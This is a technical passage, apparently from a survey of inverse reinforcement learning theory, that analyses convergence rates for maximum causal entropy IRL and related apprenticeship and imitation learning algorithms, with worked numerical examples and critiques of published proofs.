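The batch form of MCE-IRL starts from a fixed set of demonstrations and computes their average feature sum, μ_E, once. It then repeatedly solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights, computes the feature expectations of the resulting policy, and takes one gradient step. Gleave and Toyer call this dual ascent and run it until the weights stop changing. For linear rewards the loss L(λ) is convex, so the standard theorems on gradient descent apply. Their guarantees depend on how sharply the loss curves and on the distance to its minimum, which can be infinite in IRL.

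### What the standard theorems promise

Let M be an upper bound on the curvature of the loss in every direction, usually called the smoothness constant. With a fixed step size η of at most 1/M, gradient descent satisfies

L(λₖ) − L(λ*) ≤ ‖λ₀ − λ*‖² / (2ηk)

after k steps, so the excess loss falls at least as fast as 1/k. The bound on the curvature ensures that a step does not overshoot, and that it lowers the loss by at least η/2 times the squared length of the gradient. Convexity ensures that the gradient is not too small: if the excess loss is h and the minimum is a distance D away, the gradient has length at least h/D. Each step therefore removes at least ηh²/(2D²), and a quantity that loses a fixed multiple of its own square at every step falls like 1/k.

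If the curvature is also at least m > 0 everywhere between the learner and λ*, each step multiplies the distance to λ* by at most 1 − ηm, so convergence is linear. With η = 1/M, the number of steps needed is about M/m times the logarithm of the factor by which the distance should shrink. Exact gradients have no component along flat directions, so m only has to bound the curvature in the other directions.

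M depends on the size of the features and on how far ahead the learner looks. Discounting by γ is equivalent to an undiscounted world that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. In that world, the curvature along any direction is the part of the variance of the total feature sum that comes from the learner's own choices. It can't exceed the mean square of the total. If no feature vector is longer than R, the total is at most R times the number of steps, whose mean square is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)². Therefore

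M ≤ (1 + γ)R² / (1 − γ)²

With an undiscounted horizon of T steps, the same argument gives M ≤ R²T². For R = 1, the discounted bound is 190 at γ = 0.9 and 19,900 at γ = 0.99, so the guaranteed safe step size shrinks about a hundredfold. These are worst-case bounds, and the actual curvature is often much smaller.

### The one-weight example

In the one-state example, the demonstrator takes the first action 80% of the time and λ* = 1.386. The update with step size 1 is λ ← λ + 0.8 − σ(λ). Starting from zero, it gives:

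| Step k | λ | Distance to λ* | Ratio to previous distance | Excess loss | 1/k guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.386 | – | 0.193 | – |
| 1 | 0.300 | 1.086 | 0.784 | 0.114 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 0.861 | 0.792 | 0.069 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.697 | 0.689 | 0.801 | 0.043 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 0.830 | 0.557 | 0.808 | 0.028 | 0.240 |
| 10 | 1.213 | 0.173 | 0.830 | 0.0025 | 0.096 |
| 20 | 1.358 | 0.029 | 0.838 | 0.00007 | 0.048 |

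The curvature falls from 0.25 at λ = 0 to 0.16 at λ*, so the ratio lies between 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, and it approaches 0.84. At that rate the weight is within 0.001 of its target after about 40 steps. The 1/k guarantee holds throughout but soon becomes very loose, because it doesn't depend on the curvature at the minimum.

A step size of 1 is smaller than necessary here. M is 0.25, so the theorem allows a step size of 4, which brings the weight within 0.001 of its target in about six iterations.

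The starting point matters more than the formula for linear convergence suggests. At λ = 10 the curvature is only 0.000045. For a learner that starts there with step size 1, the usual version of the theorem, based on this curvature, guarantees only that the squared distance shrinks by a factor of 0.999955 per step. At that rate, halving the distance would take about 30,000 steps. But the gradient is almost exactly 0.2 that far out, so the learner moves 0.2 per step and halves the distance in 22 steps.

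### Noisy gradients

Sometimes the learner can compute its policy exactly but has to estimate the policy's feature expectations by running it a number of times. The gradient is then right on average but noisy. With a fixed step size η, the guarantee for the average of the first k weight vectors becomes

expected excess loss ≤ D²/(2ηk) + ηG²/2

where D is the initial distance to λ* and G² bounds the mean squared length of the noisy gradient. The second term does not shrink with k. A smaller step reduces it but slows the decline of the first term, and the best compromise, η = D/(G√k), gives DG/√k.

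The same noise appears if the learner in the example sees a single fresh choice at each step instead of the exact average. With a fixed step of 0.1, λ eventually fluctuates around 1.386 with a standard deviation of about 0.22. With a step of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.07, but the learner approaches λ* ten times more slowly. When the curvature has a positive lower bound, steps that shrink like 1/k improve the rate for the loss from 1/√k to 1/k. Noise rules out linear convergence to the exact minimum unless the noise shrinks to zero, for example because the learner uses more runs at each successive step.

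### Demonstrators who never vary

A demonstrator who always takes the first action leaves the theorems without a λ* to measure distance from, since the loss, log(1 + exp(−λ)), has no minimum at any finite weight. With step size 1, each update adds 1/(1 + exp(λ)) to λ. Once λ is fairly large, that is close to exp(−λ), and adding exp(−λ) to λ raises exp(λ) by about 1. After k steps exp(λ) is therefore about k, λ is about ln k, and the loss is about 1/k:

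| Steps | λ | Probability of first action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.906 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

A weaker form of the 1/k theorem still holds. Its proof works for any comparison point u, not only for a minimum, and gives L(λₖ) ≤ L(u) + ‖λ₀ − u‖²/(2ηk). Taking u = ln k bounds the loss by roughly (ln k)²/(2k), which is only a logarithmic factor worse than the original bound. Linear convergence cannot be recovered, because the curvature at λ = ln k is only about 1/k.

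The same thing can happen in problems with more than one state. Suppose the demonstrator is exactly optimal for some reward w · φ and reaches a state where some action is strictly worse than the best one. A soft Bellman policy gives every action positive probability, so it always collects less of w · φ than the demonstrator, and the gradient is not zero at any finite λ. The teacher of Kamalaruban and colleagues, who follows an ordinary optimal policy, is normally a demonstrator of this kind. Small samples can have the same effect. A demonstrator who takes the first action 80% of the time has an 11% chance of taking it in all of ten choices, and the weight of a learner fitted to those ten choices grows without bound.

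This matters mainly to someone who wants the weights, because the weights they get depend on when they stop gradient descent. The policy is already nearly perfect after 1,000 steps.

### Bounding or penalising the weights

One fix is to require ‖λ‖ ≤ B and, after each gradient step, move λ to the nearest point that satisfies the bound. A minimum then always exists, and within the bound the curvature in every non-flat direction stays above a positive constant, so convergence is linear again. With B = 3, the learner who watches the invariable demonstrator stops at λ = 3, a value set by the choice of B rather than by the data, and takes the first action 95.3% of the time. The same bound has no effect for the 80% demonstrator, since λ* already satisfies it.

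The other repair adds (c/2)‖λ‖² to the loss. This raises the curvature by c in every direction, so each step of size 1/(M + c) multiplies the error by at most 1 − c/(M + c), wherever the learner starts. The penalty also fixes the weights along flat directions, by shrinking them to zero. But it biases every estimate, including those that needed no repair:

| Penalty c | Weight, invariable demonstrator | Probability of first action | Weight, 80% demonstrator | Probability of first action |
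|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value | 1 | 1.386 | 0.800 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.966 | 1.307 | 0.787 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.837 | 0.897 | 0.710 |

A small penalty shrinks the estimate by a fraction of about c/(c + curvature) in each direction of curvature. Weights that the demonstrations determine well barely change, while weights on rarely relevant features shrink a lot, so the penalty changes the ratios between weights as well as their overall size. Reducing c reduces the bias but also the guaranteed speed of convergence. In this example, the guaranteed factor per step is 0.962 at c = 0.01 and 0.996 at c = 0.001.

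Both repairs relax the requirement that the features match. The bound is equivalent to choosing the policy that maximises

H(π) − B‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

and the penalty to choosing the one that maximises

H(π) − ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖²/(2c)

In either case the learned policy matches μ_E less closely but has more entropy. This trade-off is often sensible when μ_E is estimated from a few demonstrations and is therefore only approximate.

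### How exact the inner loop has to be

So far each policy has been exact. With an infinite horizon, the learner has to stop soft value iteration somewhere, and some error remains.

Each sweep multiplies the largest error in Q by at most γ, because the log-sum-exp of a set of numbers can't change by more than the largest change in any of them, and averaging over next states can't increase an error. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, state the corresponding result for ordinary value iteration, where a maximum takes the place of the log-sum-exp. An error of δ takes at most

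log(initial error / δ) / (1 − γ)

sweeps, and the same count holds for the soft version. The learner doesn't know its true error, but it can bound it. If the last sweep changed no entry of Q by more than Δ, the remaining error is at most γΔ/(1 − γ).

An error in Q reaches the gradient through the policy. If every entry of Q is within δ of the truth, at most δ/2 of the probability in any state sits on the wrong actions. Moving one unit of probability between two actions changes the expected feature sum from that state by at most 2R/(1 − γ). The learner makes such a choice at every time step, and the discounted weights of those steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). Altogether

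gradient error ≤ Rδ / (1 − γ)²

For example, take two actions, R = 1, rewards between −1 and 1, and a first guess of Q = 0. At γ = 0.9, a gradient error of at most 0.001 requires δ = 0.00001, and 136 sweeps are enough. At γ = 0.99, δ has to be a hundred times smaller, and the count rises to 2,114. Most of the increase comes from the slower contraction, since the number of sweeps grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks.

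If the curvature is at least m and the gradient error is at most e, each step multiplies the existing error in λ by at most 1 − ηm and adds at most ηe, so the distance to λ* settles at no more than e/m. In the example, a gradient error of 0.001 could shift the final weight by about 0.006. To reach full accuracy, the learner has to run more sweeps as the weights converge.

Starting each inner loop from the previous Q instead of from zero saves much of this work. Suppose γ = 0.9, the step size is 1/190 and the gradient has length 0.01. The next step then changes Q by at most 0.0005, and 38 sweeps reach the accuracy that takes 136 from zero. Q needs less correction as λ gets closer to its target, so some algorithms improve the policy only a little between gradient steps instead of finishing the inner loop.

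### Earlier feature-matching algorithms

Abbeel and Ng's method also alternates between planning and adjusting weights, but it plans with an ordinary optimal policy. Their max-margin version needs a quadratic-program solver at each iteration. Their simpler projection version keeps a single point, the feature expectations of a mixture of the policies found so far. The weights are the current shortfall, which is the vector from that point to μ_E. The algorithm finds the best policy for those weights, draws the line through the point and the new policy's feature expectations, and moves the point to the place on the line closest to μ_E. It stops when the shortfall has length at most ε. On the 128-by-128 grid with 64 features, the two versions converged at similar rates, with projection slightly faster on average over 40 runs.

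In the one-state example, projection finishes in one step. Suppose it starts from the policy that always takes the second action, which has feature expectation 0. The shortfall is 0.8, the best policy for that shortfall has feature expectation 1, and the line between 0 and 1 passes through 0.8. The result is a policy that chooses at random at the start of each episode, always taking the first action with probability 0.8 and otherwise always taking the second.

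Progress can be much slower with more features. As the weights change, the optimal policy stays the same over a range and then jumps to another one, so the algorithm has to average many extreme policies to reach a target between them. Both of Abbeel and Ng's versions have the iteration bound given earlier, which grows like d ln d with the number of features d.

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, reduced the dependence on d. They treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the environment picks the reward weights, to make the apprentice look as bad as possible next to the demonstrator, and the apprentice picks a policy. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. In each round the apprentice plans optimally for the current weights. The algorithm then multiplies each weight by a factor that is smaller the further the apprentice is ahead on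 that feature, so the weight moves to the features where the apprentice lags. The final answer is an equal mixture of the policies from all T rounds. If planning and estimation are exact and the reward is linear in the features,

T ≥ 81 ln d / (2(1 − γ)²ε²)

rounds are enough for the optimisation part of the guarantee. Going from 64 features to 1,000, with ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, raises this number by two thirds, from about 16,800 to 28,000. The order-of-magnitude expression in Abbeel and Ng's theorem grows about 22-fold.

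The guarantees also differ. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice matches the demonstrator's features, so it performs about the same, even if the demonstrator is poor. Syed and Schapire's apprentice does at least as well as the demonstrator, up to ε, and can do better, because the algorithm assumes that more of every feature is good. If we don't know whether more of each feature is good, we can include every feature along with its negative. This raises ln d only slightly, but any gain on a feature is then an equal loss on its negative, so the algorithm no longer guarantees any improvement over the demonstrator.

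Syed and Schapire also account for imperfect planning. A policy whose value is within ε_P of the best adds ε_P to the total error, and an error of ε_F in its feature expectations adds 2ε_F. Planning error can be measured as a shortfall in value because the game only requires a policy that scores well against the current weights, even if its feature expectations are quite different from the optimal policy's. MCE-IRL needs the feature expectations of one particular soft policy, so its inner-loop error has to be measured in the policy itself.

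For gradient descent on the soft problem, the quantity to compare is the length of the gradient, which is the feature gap. When a finite λ* exists, the gap after k steps is at most 2‖λ₀ − λ*‖/(ηk), so reducing it to ε takes on the order of 1/ε steps rather than 1/ε². The rate is better because entropy makes the policy change smoothly with the weights, so a single policy can match the target and the learner can approach it without averaging. With features between 0 and 1, the bound still grows in proportion to d, because R² can be as large as d. It also depends on ‖λ*‖, which is infinite for many deterministic demonstrators. The two older bounds have no such term because their weights are bounded from the start.

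Some methods that use hard-max planning can also beat 1/ε². The projection method is a slight variant of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm from convex optimisation, and a small modification gives it a linear rate in ε, but methods in the style of Syed and Schapire can't beat 1/ε².

### Infinite horizons and average rewards

*Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) explains that the original causal-entropy problem, stated in terms of whole action sequences, fails with an infinite horizon because the probability of a sequence is then a product of infinitely many factors below one. Bloem and Bambos (2014), in *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, replaced this formulation with one that uses discounted entropy and discounted feature matching, and showed that soft Bellman policies solve the resulting problem. Zhou, Bloem and Bambos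 (2018), in *Infinite Time Horizon Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recast the problem in terms of occupancy measures. In those variables, the constraints on features and on how visits flow between states are linear and the entropy is concave, so the infinite-horizon problem is convex, even though it is not convex in the action probabilities.

Without discounting, the contraction by γ disappears. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) work in this setting in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*. A mean-field game models a very large population in which each agent responds to the distribution of everyone's states rather than to particular individuals. The demonstrator is such a population in equilibrium, and the learner knows the population's state distribution and long-run average features exactly.

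When rewards are linear and the state distribution is known, the inner loop is unnecessary. The dual loss becomes the logarithm of a single sum over all state-action pairs, with extra multipliers that force the learner's state distribution to match the population's. Each gradient step takes one pass over the pairs. Alkır and colleagues prove that this loss is smooth, and that its curvature has a positive lower bound on any bounded region if the features, transition probabilities and state indicators vary independently enough to span the whole parameter space. Gradient descent therefore converges linearly, at a rate that depends on the region between the starting point and the minimum. The proof assumes that a finite minimum exists.

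Their own numerical example does not satisfy these conditions. Agents have one of ten levels of malware infection, from 0 to 0.9, and either do nothing, in which case the infection stays the same or gets worse, or pay for a repair that resets it to 0. With ten states, two actions and three features, the parameter space has 21 dimensions, but the 20 state-action pairs give only 19 differences to span it. That alone would create flat directions, which gradient descent does not move along. The more serious problem is that the loss has no minimum. In equilibrium every agent at level 0.5 or above repairs, and equal shares of the population sit at each level from 0.4 to 0.9. If agents at 0.5 sometimes did nothing, some would stay at 0.5 and none would return to 0.4, so the shares could not be equal. Matching the state distribution therefore requires agents at 0.5 to repair with probability 1, which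 no finite multipliers can produce. After 80,000 steps the learner repairs there with probability 0.864, and the loss curve has flattened out, as it does when a weight grows like ln k.

Alkır and colleagues also treat rewards from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a flexible class of functions with no fixed list of features. This version does need soft value iteration. To make the iteration a contraction, they assume that each next state has a minimum probability that holds for every current state and action, and that these minimums have a positive sum. They then subtract the minimums from the transition probabilities, which shifts every Q value by the same constant and so leaves the policy unchanged. The remaining transition probabilities sum to κ < 1, and κ acts as a discount factor.

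For these rewards, the theorem bounds the gradient of the log-likelihood. Among the first K iterates, the smallest squared gradient length is at most 2/(ηK) times the initial gap between the log-likelihood and its upper limit. The gradient therefore tends to zero, but the theorem does not prove that the parameters converge, and it gives no rate for the policy. The log-likelihood is concave in these parameters, for the same reason that L is convex, so the stronger 1/k rate for the loss also applies whenever a finite optimum exists.

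In a second example, consumers stay with or leave one of two service providers, and κ is 0.8. The learner starts from a fifty-fifty policy, so the initial gap is ln 2. With a step size of 0.0009, the theorem guarantees that the smallest gradient length in 80,000 steps is at most 0.139. The final gradient length was 0.016, well below this bound. The consumers never vary their choices here either, so again no finite optimum exists, and the largest error in the learner's action probabilities was still 0.065.

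## What guarantees remain when the policy is only improved a little at each step?

Exact MCE-IRL solves a complete control problem before every change to the reward weights. In the earlier example with known transitions, that took 136 sweeps of soft value iteration per gradient step at γ = 0.9 and 2,114 at γ = 0.99. If the learner does not know the transition probabilities, or if the states are the joint angles and speeds of a robot, each solution takes a whole run of reinforcement learning. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of sampled updates needed to estimate Q to accuracy ε with a neural network at about 1/ε². An accuracy of 0.01 then takes on the order of 10,000 updates, and the estimate is out of date after the next gradient step.

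Most of this work is redundant, because one gradient step changes Q only slightly. A single-loop algorithm improves the policy once, uses the improved policy to take one gradient step on the reward weights, and repeats. The learner never has the exact policy for its current weights, so every gradient is biased. Convergence depends on whether the policy improves fast enough as the weights change.

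### Why the reward has to move slowly

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and the learner chooses once between entering a room, which gives a reward of λ at every step from then on, and staying outside, which gives no reward. The value of entering is λ/(1 − γ) = 10λ. The demonstrator enters 80% of the time, so the target weight is λ* = (ln 4)/10 ≈ 0.139. The learner keeps an estimate q of the value of entering and enters with probability σ(q). One sweep of soft value iteration replaces q with λ + 0.9q.

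With exact policies and a step size of 0.04, the weight rises from 0 to 0.120, 0.133 and then 0.137 in three steps. With one sweep per reward step, the weight climbs for six steps and peaks at 0.417, three times its target. The estimate q still reflects the low weights of earlier steps, so the learner enters too rarely and the algorithm keeps raising the weight. With a step size of 0.001, the weight changes slowly enough for q to track it, so the weight rises to its target without overshooting and comes within 0.001 of it after about 250 steps.

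At the larger step size, the oscillation shrinks by about 5% per step and eventually dies out, but this depends on the order of the updates. If the learner computes the gradient from the policy it had before the sweep, the weight does not settle for any step size above 0.0625, although exact gradient descent converges near the target for step sizes up to 0.125.

A two-timescale algorithm updates one quantity quickly and another slowly, so that the fast one tracks the slow one. Here the policy is the fast quantity and the reward weights are the slow one. For a fixed reward, the policy's error shrinks by a constant factor per step, but the reward weights have no such guarantee in general.

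### A single-loop algorithm and its rates

Zeng, Li and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. Each of the K iterations of their algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Set the new policy to be proportional to exp(Q) in every state. This update is called soft policy iteration.
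3. Draw one demonstration and one trajectory from the new policy, add up the discounted reward gradients ∇r along each, and move the weights by η times the difference.

The proof follows the largest error in Q, meaning the gap between the Q-function of the current policy and that of the optimal soft policy for the current weights. If no reward gradient is longer than R, a change of size δ in the weights moves either Q-function by at most Rδ/(1 − γ). Soft policy iteration shrinks the old error by a factor of γ, so

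new error ≤ γ · old error + 2R/(1 − γ) · (change in the weights)

The sampled gradient has length at most 2R/(1 − γ), so the weights change by at most 2ηR/(1 − γ) per step. Summing the geometric series, the error settles at no more than

4ηR² / (1 − γ)³

For R = 1 this is 4,000η at γ = 0.9 and 4,000,000η at γ = 0.99. The bound is loose. In the room example, it is 4 for a step size of 0.001, but the actual lag never exceeds 0.3. The proof relies on the error being proportional to η, so the learner can make it arbitrarily small by changing the reward more slowly.

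A slower reward also takes longer to arrive. Zeng and colleagues use a step size proportional to K^(−s), for some s between 0 and 1, where K is the total number of iterations and the user fixes it in advance. The average error in the log-probabilities of the policy is then of order K^(−s) + K^(−1). The average squared length of the gradient is of order

K^(−s) + K^(−(1−s)) + K^(−1)

The first term comes from sampling noise and policy lag, which large steps make worse, and the second comes from how far the weights still have to move. At s = 1/2 the two terms balance, and both the policy error and the squared gradient fall like 1/√K. This is the standard rate for noisy gradient descent on a non-convex loss, so the lagging policy slows convergence by only a constant factor.

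Their main figure of 1/ε² iterations is the number needed to reduce the *squared* gradient to ε. For a linear reward, the gradient is the gap in feature expectations. This gap falls as K^(−1/4) after K iterations, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many iterations. The bounds also apply to the average over all iterations, not to the last iteration, which most people would keep.

The theorem requires two assumptions. The first is that, under every policy, the distribution over states approaches a long-run distribution at a geometric rate. The second is that the reward gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with the weights, which is true of any reward that is linear in bounded features.

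The first step of the algorithm also requires the exact Q-function of the current policy. In a finite MDP, computing it means solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state-action pair, so the "single" loop still includes some of the inner loop's computation. (In the room example, exact evaluation would remove the lag, because the learner has no choices left once it has entered.) Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the exact Q-function is usually unavailable in practice.

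They also prove strong duality for linear rewards with an infinite horizon. The lowest expected negative log-likelihood equals the highest entropy that any feature-matching policy can reach, up to a minus sign that the printed theorem omits. Since the loss is convex here, every stationary point is a global optimum, and they conclude that the algorithm finds the optimal reward in finite time.

However, the algorithm does not keep the weights bounded. If the demonstrator's behavior never varies, the gradient can tend to zero while the weights diverge to infinity, as they do with exact policies.

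### What a stationary point promises

For nonlinear rewards, the theorem guarantees only that the gradient becomes small. The gradient has ∇r in place of the features, so at a stationary point the learner matches the demonstrator on ∇r at the current weights, and no small change of weights improves the likelihood to first order. How tightly this match constrains the learner's behaviour depends on how rich ∇r is as a set of features.

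In the earlier one-state example with reward λ², ∇r is zero at λ = 0, so a learner that starts there never moves. Sampling noise doesn't help, because every sampled gradient is zero too. This particular stationary point is harmless in practice, since λ grows by about 60% per step for a learner that starts at λ = 0.01 with step size 1.

A local minimum is harder to escape. Suppose the reward for the first action rises to 0.5 as λ grows, then dips, and later rises past ln 4. A learner that starts before the dip can settle at the first peak, where it takes the first action 62% of the time and any small change in λ makes the fit worse. The squared gradient still goes to zero, as the theorem guarantees, so a plot of it would look the same as if the learner had succeeded.

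### The robot experiments

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on robots simulated in MuJoCo, using one demonstration per task. The rewards and policies were neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Before each reward step, they ran 10 episodes of soft actor-critic instead of exact soft policy iteration. Soft actor-critic is a standard algorithm for learning soft policies with neural networks.

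The table gives the average score under the true reward, with the spread over six runs. Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrated actions by supervised learning. GAIL trains a network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's and uses the network's output as a reward. f-IRL fits a reward by comparing how often the learner and the demonstrator visit each state.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | f-IRL | New method, state-only reward | New method, state-action reward | Demonstrator |
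|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 ± 204 | 3,075 ± 237 | 3,090 ± 18 | 3,122 ± 287 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 3,302 ± 244 | 4,376 ± 230 | 4,473 ± 167 | 4,087 ± 195 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 ± 144 | 4,464 ± 332 | 4,380 ± 394 | 4,505 ± 121 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 ± 422 | 4,572 ± 170 | 4,675 ± 26 | 4,984 ± 178 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 ± 714 | 5,244 ± 164 | 5,390 ± 162 | 5,241 ± 72 | 5,351 |

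The new method clearly beats behaviour cloning and GAIL. Its lead over f-IRL, which is also single-loop but has no convergence guarantee, is mostly smaller than the spread between runs. The main exception is the state-action version on Ant. With ten demonstrations, f-IRL scores highest of these methods on Hopper and Humanoid.

The authors also tested whether the learned reward is useful in a changed environment. They learned a state-only reward from a four-legged robot and used it to train a version with two disabled legs. The new policy scored 188, compared with 156 using the reward from f-IRL and 320 using the true reward. IQ-Learn, which trains one soft Q-function and derives both the policy and the reward from it, scored −1. A Q-function depends on how the original robot moves, so a reward derived from an inaccurate Q-function transfers badly.

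These results provide little evidence about the theorem, because the experiments satisfy neither its exact-Q requirement nor its smoothness assumption. The smoothness assumption fails because the reward network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose gradient is discontinuous at zero.

### When the learner has only samples

In *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024) replace the exact Q-function with estimates. They assume a generative model, a simulator that the learner can start from any state and action. This assumption suits a driving simulator much better than a real car. Chi and colleagues call sampling from a generative model idealised, and say it helps set theoretical benchmarks and find the statistical limits of learning.

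Each sampled trajectory continues with probability γ after every step, so it lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. The undiscounted sum of features along the trajectory is an unbiased estimate of the infinite discounted sum. The learner estimates Q for every state-action pair, performs one round of soft policy iteration with the estimates, and takes one noisy gradient step on the reward. It keeps the sum of the absolute values of the reward weights at or below 1. A temperature τ multiplies the entropy, so the policy is proportional to exp(Q/τ), and a smaller τ lets the bounded weights represent more deterministic behaviour.

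The first theorem concerns the average of the weights over all T iterations. It bounds how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible total of reward and entropy under the averaged reward. When τ = 1 and some allowed reward fits the demonstrator exactly, this shortfall equals the excess loss in earlier sections. The shortfall shrinks like 1/√T, so reducing it to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. The rate is the same when the policies are exact and the gradients are noisy.

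The proof treats the algorithm as a game between a policy player and a reward player. Each reward step is of order 1/√T, which keeps the policy's shortfall at the same order. A standard result on online gradient descent also bounds the reward player's average regret at order 1/√T. Because the loss is convex, the loss at the averaged weights is no greater than the average loss over the iterations.

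The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, some allowed reward must make the demonstrator nearly optimal, and any remaining error adds to the bound. Second, the learner's policies must visit each state at least 1/ϑ times as often as the corresponding optimal policies do. A starting distribution that covers every state guarantees that ϑ is finite, but it can be large. With 100 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.9, the general bound on ϑ is 1,000, and the proof then guarantees only a 0.1% reduction in the policy's shortfall per step.

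### Why a close policy costs more than a good reward

In their second theorem, Renard and colleagues aim for a recovered reward whose optimal policy is close to the demonstrator's policy in every state. They measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of actions. Getting within a distance of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples.

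Guaranteeing a small distance between the two policies takes more samples than guaranteeing a small shortfall, because the shortfall can shrink with the square of the distance. The demonstrator's shortfall is proportional to the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies, which by Pinsker's inequality is at least twice the squared total variation distance. In the one-state example, λ = 0 gives a distance of 0.3 and an excess loss of 0.193, slightly above 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. At λ = 1.3, the distance is 0.014 and the excess loss is about 0.0006. To guarantee a distance of ε, the learner has to reduce the shortfall to the order of ε². Replacing ε with ε² in the 1/ε² sample requirement gives 1/ε⁴, so guaranteeing a tenfold smaller distance takes 10,000 times as many samples.

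The guarantee covers every state, so it also depends on how often the demonstrator visits the least-visited state. If that frequency is a hundred times lower, the shortfall has to be a hundred times smaller, which again takes 10,000 times as many samples.

The stronger target rules out some differences in behavior that matching feature expectations allows. Suppose a state offers two actions with the same constant feature, the demonstrator picks each half the time, and the learner always picks the second. Their feature expectations agree exactly, so the learner is perfect by the measures that earlier work on apprenticeship learning used, but the total variation distance is 0.5.

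The exponent 4 may be larger than necessary, because the proof uses only the convexity of the loss. Bounded weights also keep the curvature positive in every direction that affects behaviour, so with shrinking steps the excess loss can fall like 1/T. Pinsker's inequality would then imply that on the order of 1/ε² samples suffice for the policy.

Other parts of the result look too optimistic:

- The sample count in the proof includes two batches of trajectories per iteration, but the algorithm needs one batch for every state-action pair. With 100 states and four actions, that is 401 batches instead of two.
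- The bound has no term for the number of demonstrations, because the proof ignores that the learned weights depend on the particular demonstrations in the sample. It is safest to read it as a result for a learner that knows the demonstrator's feature expectations.
- The proof treats the number of trajectories per batch, B, as a constant.

The last of these could change the rates. Unbiased errors in Q do not cancel out in the policy, because the learner favours whichever action it overestimates. Suppose there is one state with two actions, no reward, γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, so the correct policy chooses each action half the time. Under that policy, each sampled trajectory collects an entropy of 0.693 per step over a random number of steps with a standard deviation of 9.5. With B = 100, the difference between the two estimated Q values has a standard deviation of 0.93, and an error of that size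 changes the policy from 50/50 to roughly 72/28. More iterations don't fix this, because each one has new sampling error.

The resulting shortfall shrinks like 1/B. If B has to grow like 1/ε, the same proof gives 1/ε³ samples for the first target and 1/ε⁶ for the second. Renard and colleagues note that the method may need large batches and that they prove convergence only in expectation.

### Neural rewards

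Zhang and colleagues aim for a global optimum with a neural reward. Both the reward and the Q-function are networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, and only the first layer is trained. Such a network is close to linear in its weights when it is very wide and the weights stay near their random starting values. A nearly linear reward restores the convexity of the linear case, up to an error of order 1/√m, so a stationary point is nearly a global optimum. The proof therefore extends the linear theory to a very large set of random features. It does not cover rewards that are strongly nonlinear in their weights, such as λ².

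The theorem assumes fast mixing, as before, and a state distribution that does not put too much probability near any hyperplane. It also assumes that the soft Bellman update is a contraction on average over the visited states, which the authors call a strong assumption. Their single-loop algorithm takes one Q-learning step per reward step. In the limit of infinite width, the squared gradient falls like K^(−1/8) after K steps, which gives their figure of 1/ε⁸ steps. The gradient therefore falls like K^(−1/16), so guaranteeing a tenfold reduction takes 10¹⁶ times as many steps.

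They also analyse a nested version that runs k + 2 Q-learning steps in round k. It needs about 1/ε⁴ rounds, or about 1/ε⁸ Q-learning steps in total. By these bounds, the single-loop version saves no Q-learning steps and takes far more reward steps than the nested version.

The result has a more basic problem in its scaling. The printed network multiplies the sum over its m units by 1/m, and the algorithm keeps the Q-network's weights within a fixed distance B of their starting values. The output can then change by at most B/√m. With B = 10 and a million units, that is 0.01, so the policy stays almost uniform whatever the demonstrator does. The usual factor in this kind of analysis, 1/√m, would avoid this. The printed factor may be a slip, but it also appears in the bound on demonstrations. For m = 1,000, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and 95% confidence, the bound requires only 0.07 of a demonstration.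 The claim to recover the true reward needs at least a corrected proof.

In practice the single-loop method does well. From one demonstration, it scored 5,075 on Half-Cheetah, close to the demonstrator's 5,098 and above f-IRL's 4,650. These runs used soft actor-critic and networks with two layers of 64 units, far from the infinite-width limit.

Another way to prove convergence is to assume more about the update. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) alternates between a cautious form of Q-learning and a reward step that maximises likelihood. It assumes that the combined update is a contraction, so convergence to a unique fixed point follows from a standard theorem. It remains unclear when real problems satisfy this assumption.

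### Adversarial imitation learning

GAIL and its relatives are called adversarial imitation learning. One player looks for the reward under which the demonstrator most outperforms the learner, and the other adjusts the policy to reduce the difference. Without further penalties, this is Syed and Schapire's game with a richer set of rewards. The usual aim is a good policy, and the final reward may be of little use elsewhere.

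In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study a learner that explores an unknown environment, with no generative model, over K episodes and N demonstrations. They add two penalties to the game. The first is τ times the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy, which amounts to the entropy bonus of MCE-IRL when the reference is uniform. The second is α times the squared reward, averaged over the demonstrator's and the learner's visits.

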